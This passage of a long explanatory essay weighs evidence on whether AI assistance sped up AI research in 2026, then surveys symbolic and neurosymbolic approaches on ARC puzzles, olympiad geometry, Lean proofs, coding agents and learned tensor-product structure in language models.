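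Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The ECI scores of the best models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but the change came entirely from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic's speed-up could simply be large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistants, which were much weaker in 2024. This is a strong objection to treating the doubling alone as evidence of AI help, though METR's researchers also had internal data that nostalgebraist didn't.

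In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong user (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph as a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its larger family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. This also fits the data quite well, and it would mean that a larger model deserves some of the credit and AI a smaller but still considerable share.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about AI doing real work inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecasts predict tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's systems manage, and 41 times as long for Google's. This is evidence against the idea that AI already does research by itself. It doesn't rule out AI doubling a researcher's output, since a researcher who can hand over dozens of one-hour jobs may still get through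 much more work.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and it credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. About 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By the end of November, though, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither came with data that would let an outsider choose between them.

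For OpenAI, AI help probably didn't start the break, because a model that finished training around March 2026 depended on research from 2024 and 2025, when AI did much less of the work. AI help may well have contributed to later models. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, notes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that if progress really has sped up and AI labour isn't the reason, each unit of research effort must be yielding more than it used to.

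### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The companies already have most of the missing evidence. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the 2026 drop came with larger runs.

A plot like that still wouldn't show what the new methods contributed. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies estimate how much compute their old methods would have needed to match each new, larger model. If the gain depends on scale, part of the result comes from the larger run. He suggests that companies also test the new methods with only the previous year's compute.

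OpenAI could do the same with GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 by training one model with the old recipe and the new compute, and another with the new recipe and the old compute. Swapping only the training data would separate the effect of better text from that of better methods. If the company also reported losses per character on web pages and books as well as code, it could settle Ord's objection and the question about the tokenizer.

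These runs wouldn't distinguish a backlog from AI help, because both show up as better methods. Telling them apart would require OpenAI to publish when its researchers found each improvement and how much of the work AI did. Without that information, the trend in OpenAI's loss over the next year or so should help. A backlog would run out, and the loss would go back to falling slowly, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, already 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so the fall hadn't stopped by the end of 2026.

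## Program search, proof checkers and tools joined to neural networks, 2019–2026

The advantages of symbolic AI are much easier to see in puzzles and mathematics than in ordinary text, which follows few exact rules and gives neural networks plenty of examples to learn from. François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the best-known set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough training can produce the skill, and that a test should measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own hidden rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples.

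### One puzzle and three ways to solve it

Here is a made-up puzzle in ARC's format, much smaller than a real one. A 0 is an empty square, other digits are colours, and a slash starts a new row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 3 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 3 0 |
| Second example | 0 4 / 4 0 | 0 0 / 4 4 |
| Test | 6 6 / 0 0 / 0 6 | ? |

Both "turn the grid upside down" and "coloured squares fall to the bottom" fit the first example. Turning the second grid upside down would give 4 0 / 0 4, which is wrong, so the squares must fall. In the test grid, one square falls in the left column and two stack up in the right column, giving 0 0 / 0 6 / 6 6.

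A symbolic program can search for a rule that fits all the examples. A neural network can learn to output the answer grid without stating a rule. A language model can write a Python program, run it on the examples and try again if it fails.

Most puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, combine two or more rules, and the set leaves out puzzles that brute-force search could solve. The 2025 forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average person's score as 60 per cent.

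### AlexNot

Johan Wind won the first ARC contest, in 2020, with a program that used no neural network. It tried combinations of 142 functions that he had written by hand, and solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) returns to this approach with AlexNot, a system built without deep learning to find out what deep learning lacks.

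AlexNot searches for the program that best compresses the examples. A program that stored every output grid would be about as long as the grids themselves, so a much shorter program that produces the same outputs probably captures the pattern. The search is evolutionary: it keeps a varied set of candidate programs and alters the promising ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on ideas such as counting and movement, guide the search.

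AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the top three private scores in the 2025 contest, the lowest of which was 12.64 per cent. The comparison favours AlexNot, because anyone can study the public puzzles while writing pattern-matchers. The public set also has only 120 puzzles, so AlexNot's score amounts to 16 of them. Its low cost is much more striking, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report, puts the winning entry's cost at $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much.

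Combining AlexNot with that winning entry, a neural system called NVARC, gave 31.53 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 27.64 per cent there, compared with 24 per cent on the private puzzles, so AlexNot probably added about four points. The gain is plausible, because symbolic and neural methods tend to fail on different puzzles. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) similarly found that networks that wrote programs solved different puzzles from networks that predicted the answer directly, even after training on the same ones.

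Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They had to supply the pattern-matchers themselves, so people provided some of the knowledge that a network would get from training.

### Small networks that revise their answers

Other researchers tried to solve ARC with little data and no symbols. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*. Her Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters. It starts with a rough answer and a scratchpad, both lists of numbers. A two-layer network updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to improve the answer, and repeats both steps up to 16 times. The model scored 45 per cent on the original puzzles and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. When the foundation tested it on hidden puzzles, it scored 40 and 6.2 per cent respectively, at a cost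 of about $2 per puzzle.

Recursion may not be the main reason for the recursive networks' scores. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small ordinary Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It scored 44 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as the recursive networks.

These networks learn from roughly a thousand puzzles, which is very few for deep learning. But they also train on the solved examples in the test puzzles, with only the test answers hidden, and their designers typically make extra puzzles by rotating the originals and swapping their colours. These variants teach the network that most rules don't depend on direction or particular colours, much as the rotated letters did for Omniglot.

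Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by late 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, above AlexNot and NVARC combined. The score shows that a small network can get this far without a language model's pretraining. It doesn't show that the model needed little data, because some small models train on many synthetic puzzles.

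### From 3 to 91 per cent

The highest scores came from large models. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. He wrote that language models without extra reasoning scored zero on the test, and that scaling up alone would not close the gaps in ability it exposed (quoted in Willison, 2025). A month later, OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 per cent.

Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest in December 2026 with 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles, and that three other teams passed 85 per cent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the winning system ran offline, so it could not use a company's largest models.

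Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a leading entry in which several copies of an open language model with 176 billion parameters write programs for a puzzle and test them in separate workspaces. Another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder removed some of the model's parts and stored many of the remaining parameters in three bits each to fit it on the contest's four modest graphics cards.

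| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% (public puzzles) | $0.000035 | None, but people wrote its functions and pattern-matchers |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 6.2% (hidden) | About $2 | About a thousand puzzles, with altered copies |
| NVARC | 24% (private) | $0.20 | Pretraining text and synthetic puzzles |
| Frieder's agents | 87.22% (leaderboard) | About 12 minutes of GPU time | Pretraining text, then further training |

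(Frieder's cost assumes that the run's 48 GPU-hours covered 240 puzzles.)

Kamradt was right that larger language models alone did not close the gap, at least in the year after he wrote. The systems that closed it used large networks, reinforcement learning and programs that they tested on the examples. Contest scores can't show how much each of these contributed, and Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

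In an early experiment in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each of the original puzzles. Software kept the programs that reproduced the puzzle's examples. This method solved about 50 per cent of a public set, far more than GPT-4o solved by answering directly. GPT-4o often wrote incorrect programs, but running them on the examples showed which ones to discard. A grid produced directly can't be checked this way, because the correct answer is hidden from the solver.

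### The same model with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. Scores depend partly on how few actions the player needs.

These are some of the latest scores. In the standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider's setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, which outsiders can't read.

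| Model | Standard test | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the rest from Faisal. The differences between the columns do not come from a larger network or more training. OpenAI had found the same thing with GPT-5.6, whose scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning between moves and condense long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). That model had already solved a long-standing problem in graph theory, so its low scores on simple games were partly due to the test setup.

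### AlphaGeometry's missing points

In mathematics, people have already written the rules, and a computer can check every step of a proof. *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which proves theorems in plane geometry using a symbolic deduction engine and a neural network.

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB equal to AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine applies its rules to the given facts until it can derive nothing new. If it hasn't reached the goal, the network proposes an addition to the diagram, such as a point D halfway between B and C. The engine then runs again and derives that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems, the system may repeat these steps many times.

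The network chooses which points to add to a diagram, a task that rules handle badly because the options are endless. It learned from 100 million theorems and proofs that the engine derived from random diagrams drawn by software. About 9 million of these needed an extra construction. As with AlphaZero, explicit rules made it easy to generate training examples.

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

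| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without its general training on proofs | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without extra training on constructions | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine solved 14 problems alone, 18 with hand-written suggestions and 25 with the network. An average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

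The symbolic baseline used to judge AlphaGeometry was too weak. Wu's method, from the 1970s, gives the points coordinates, turns the theorem into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) solved 15 with it, in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists and AlphaGeometry to Outperform Gold Medalists at IMO Geometry*. Combined with older deduction methods, it solved 21 on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, bringing their combined total to 27.

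In 2025, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, by Duan, Liang and colleagues, cast doubt on whether the network was needed. It reported that adding points at random was enough to match a silver medallist, and that with better hand-written rules for choosing the points, the system solved 28 of the 30 problems without a neural network. AlphaGeometry's ablation had shown only that its network beat one particular set of hand-written rules, not that solving geometry problems requires a network.

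Plane geometry suits symbolic methods unusually well, though. It has a small set of objects and relations, and Wu's method can prove many of its theorems mechanically. No comparable method covers the rest of olympiad mathematics.

### AlphaProof and Lean

DeepMind built AlphaProof for algebra and number theory. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A small, trusted part of Lean's software checks every step.

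To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, a user first writes the numbers as 2m and 2n. The user must then supply a whole number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k. The user supplies m + n, and a built-in algebra routine confirms the equation. Lean would reject a proof that used m instead, because the equation would then be true only when n is zero.

In AlphaProof, a neural network takes the user's place and proposes proof steps. Lean runs them and returns whatever is left to prove, and a tree search like AlphaZero's decides which lines of proof to pursue. Because Lean ensures that every finished proof is valid, training can reward proofs without a human marker. For practice, another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with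 Reinforcement Learning*). Many of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Their combined 28 points were one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. Some proofs took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. While working on a problem, AlphaProof generated many variations of it and trained on them.

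Lean was part of the search here. It gave the network the goals left to prove after each step and provided the reward during training, so the system would not have worked without it.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean and within the contest's time limits. Olympiad markers graded DeepMind's proofs, and OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own.

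Formal methods did equally well that year. The company Harmonic reported in *Aristotle* (2025) that its system had also solved five of the six problems, with proofs that Lean checked. The system combined a search for Lean proofs with informal reasoning and a separate geometry solver. Lean proofs give much more certainty than informal ones, because a reader only has to check that the theorem has been stated correctly instead of going through the proof line by line.

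The informal systems are harder to reconcile with the idea that networks need symbols to reason. The models wrote a lot of mathematical notation, which is itself symbolic, but no separate component applied rules to what they wrote, and nothing stopped them from writing an invalid step.

### What Lean did for the proofs of 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were proving research conjectures, and the announcements often mentioned the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's models, for example, proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI, October 2026). The models found the proof on 18 October and the Lean version followed the next day, so Lean checked a proof that already existed.

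The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how far a quantum computer can outperform an ordinary one at answering questions about most random inputs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November with a system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean is again known only to have certified the finished proof, which human experts have also read and understood. The system may also have tested intermediate steps in Lean, which would make Lean part of the search. A log of the run would show whether it did, which can't be determined from a certificate of the finished proof.

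Faisal reports the ARC Prize organisers' view that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. If "formalised" means written in Lean, the local smoothing proof came first and the formalisation afterwards. If it only means stated precisely, these conjectures were formalised long before AI could prove them.

Checking still matters, because a network that produces hundreds of plausible proofs is not much use if experts need weeks to find the mistakes in each. A checker used afterwards gives people a reason to trust a proof, but it doesn't explain how the network found it.

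### Agents that write their own programs

Coding agents are the most common way of joining neural networks to symbolic software. A language model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. It might search files, edit a program, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-3 use this loop to learn a game. They try a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. The network's parameters don't change, so whatever the agent learns about the game is in its files and context window, where a person can read it. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard with a single graphics card.

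The interpreter that runs a coding agent's programs lets it apply a rule exactly to any input, an ability neural networks have historically lacked. Marcus's networks of 1997 turned 15 into 14 when they should have copied it, but a coding agent can write a one-line program that copies any number. The agent's network still has to work out from the examples that copying is the right rule, and the interpreter can't help if every example fits a wrong rule too.

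In 2024 Marcus cited AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as signs that the future of AI was neurosymbolic. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he extended the argument to language models that call a code interpreter. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called that model's use of symbols "*extraordinarily* vindicating", though he added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. ARC Prize had found that the model described the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. One of its notes begins "L8: hub q2", which records the level and the orientation of part of the game. A year earlier, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* had listed interpreting symbols among the things people find easy and AI finds hard.

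He is right about the label, since a code interpreter is an explicit symbolic component. He also deserves credit for arguing in his 2022 essay that symbolic systems do many computations more reliably than networks, which is why agents run programs.

Coding agents differ from the hybrids that Marcus proposed in 2018, in which the symbolic part was to do the abstraction. In a coding agent, the neural network chooses the abstraction, writes the program, controls when it runs, interprets the result and determines whether to rely on it. The interpreter only carries out instructions, as it would for a human programmer. Interpreters have barely changed since 2024, so improvements since then have come largely from networks that write better programs.

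This reply can be overstated. A human programmer without a computer would also get much less done, and Greenblatt's experiment showed that running the programs an unreliable network writes can make it far more useful. How much the network and the tools each contribute depends on the task, and can be measured by testing the same model with and without its tools.

Astra's notes are weaker evidence than they look. At its highest level of effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard test, where it could keep only its notes, and 98.6 per cent when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. This gap suggests that the compact notes left out something useful. However, the hidden reasoning may be full of the same sort of notation, so what the notes left out may also have been symbolic.

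In June 2026 Marcus predicted that a more data-efficient approach would replace today's language models. Coding agents are not that approach. Although the interpreter needs no training data, the network that writes code for it learned from an enormous amount of text. The slowrun's entries needed less data without using symbolic methods, so Marcus would have to specify where the saving will come from before a correct prediction could count as evidence in this dispute.

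### Smolensky's equation, found in trained networks

Neural networks may also develop symbolic structure on their own, like the encoding Smolensky designed by hand. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which he published with Tom McCoy, Paul Soulos and Tal Linzen in August 2026, tests whether trained networks do this.

The method starts with a guess about structure. Each item, such as a word or a letter, gets a list of numbers, f, and so does each role, r, such as "subject" or "third in the list". The equation for the whole structure is

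E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, as in Smolensky's original scheme. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, because a network need not arrange its numbers the way a person would. Software adjusts all these values until E is as close as possible to the numbers inside the trained network. The researchers then replace those numbers with E and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

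They first tried this on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. For networks that reverse lists, the best guess was that each letter's role is its position counted from both ends. With that guess, the substitute gave the right output at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten networks they trained. Guesses that ignored order or counted only from the left failed badly, which shows that the equation can't imitate just anything.

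The researchers then turned to large language models. They studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS most closely, testing it on arithmetic, logic, short Python programs and three kinds of grammatical change. They replaced the model's internal numbers for the whole problem at every layer, leaving only those for the instructions unchanged. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

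### Editing a thought

If the equation is right, changing one part of it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. In the earlier example, "John loves the girl" was (3, −1, 2, 1), and John as the lover contributed (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6). Subtracting that contribution and adding the girl's as the lover, (1.8, 2.4, 0.6, 0.8), gives (4.2, 0.6, 1.4, 0.2), which represents the girl loving herself.

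The researchers did the same inside GPT-OSS. Given −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8 inside the model, which should change its answer from −14 to −34. This type of edit worked 97.8 per cent of the time. They also moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model then usually behaved as if it had read about polite economists. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

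Editing the numbers at an item's own position was usually enough to change that item. Moving an item to a new role worked much less well without edits at other positions too, so the model seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

To check whether the method had merely memorised a separate code for each pair, such as "cats as subject", the researchers left some pairs out when fitting the equation and tested it on those. If each pair had its own arbitrary code, the fit would not help match three unfamiliar items to three places, and guessing would be right one time in six. The equation did much better than guessing for almost every network they tested, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

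### Approximately symbolic

These results support Smolensky against the claim that networks succeed without any symbolic structure. They don't quite support Fodor and Pylyshyn, who held that a network could explain systematic thought only by implementing a symbol system. An edit that fails one time in ten would be a serious fault in a real symbol system. The researchers argue that networks only approximate symbol systems.

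Their best evidence comes from a decoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct a sentence from the numbers that a language model stores at the sentence's final full stop. For complex sentences in GPT-OSS, the decoder was right 71 per cent of the time when given the model's actual numbers, but 96 per cent when given the equation's cleaner version. The decoder had been trained only on the actual numbers, so it must have learned the structure from them, and the deviations from that structure were causing its mistakes. It is not yet known whether the deviations are noise or do something useful.

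The method also requires researchers to guess the roles in advance, which is feasible for arithmetic and simple sentences but much harder for a conversation. A good fit shows that the equation captures the information the network needs, but the equation may contain more than the network does. It describes the finished representation but not how the network builds it. Analysing GPT-OSS alone took more than 3,000 GPU-hours.

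If networks represent items and roles separately, they should easily handle a familiar word in a new role, but the paper acknowledges that many experiments have found they don't. Networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. The researchers suggest that a network may learn to separate items from roles only for combinations like those it trained on. If so, symbolic structure inside a network doesn't guarantee the flexible generalisation that made people want symbols.

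### Four claims about a return

The three tests give different answers for different parts of these systems.

| Component | Explicit structure | Stated rules or search | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Yes | Yes | People wrote the parts; search finds each rule |
| Tiny Recursive Model | No | No | Learned from puzzles |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | Yes | Yes | People wrote the rules |
| AlphaGeometry's network | No | No | Learned from the engine's proofs |
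| AlphaProof's proof search in Lean | Yes | Yes, guided by a network | People wrote Lean; the network proposes the steps |
| A coding agent's network | No | No | Learned from text and practice |
| A program that the agent writes | Yes | Yes | The network wrote it |
| GPT-OSS's internal representations | No; researchers recover it approximately | No | Learned from text and later training |

People who say that symbolic AI is returning may mean any of four things:

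- **Replacement.** Symbolic programs will take over from neural networks.
- **Hybrids.** The best systems will have a symbolic part and a neural part, each with a job that the designers gave it.
- **Symbolic tools.** Networks will use symbolic software when it helps, and often write it themselves.
- **Learned structure.** Networks develop something like symbols inside their own numbers.

Symbolic methods have replaced neural networks, at most, in small areas such as olympiad geometry, where people can write down nearly everything that matters. AlexNot's score on ARC shows that symbolic search is much cheaper than people assumed, but it beats neural networks on cost, not accuracy.

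Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods clearly work, and AlphaProof needed the proof checker Lean. But AlphaGo already combined neural networks with tree search in 2016, so the success of hybrids is hardly evidence that symbolic methods are returning. The stronger claim that difficult reasoning requires a hybrid is wrong, because language models reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems without a proof checker.

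The case for symbolic tools is the easiest to make because coding agents are now in everyday use. It fits almost any view about scale, since a larger network may write better programs. Even someone who expected networks to learn everything useful by themselves could describe a coding agent as a network that has learned to use a computer.

Learned structure is compatible with the other three but doesn't support them. If networks find symbolic structure without help, that arguably weakens the case for building it in. The August 2026 paper gives defenders of built-in symbols a possible reply, which is that its networks probably saw far more examples than a person would need, and learning from a human amount of data may require some predisposition towards symbols. Nobody has yet tested this by training two language models on only as many words as a child encounters, identical except that one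 has such a predisposition built in, and checking which of them develops the structure.
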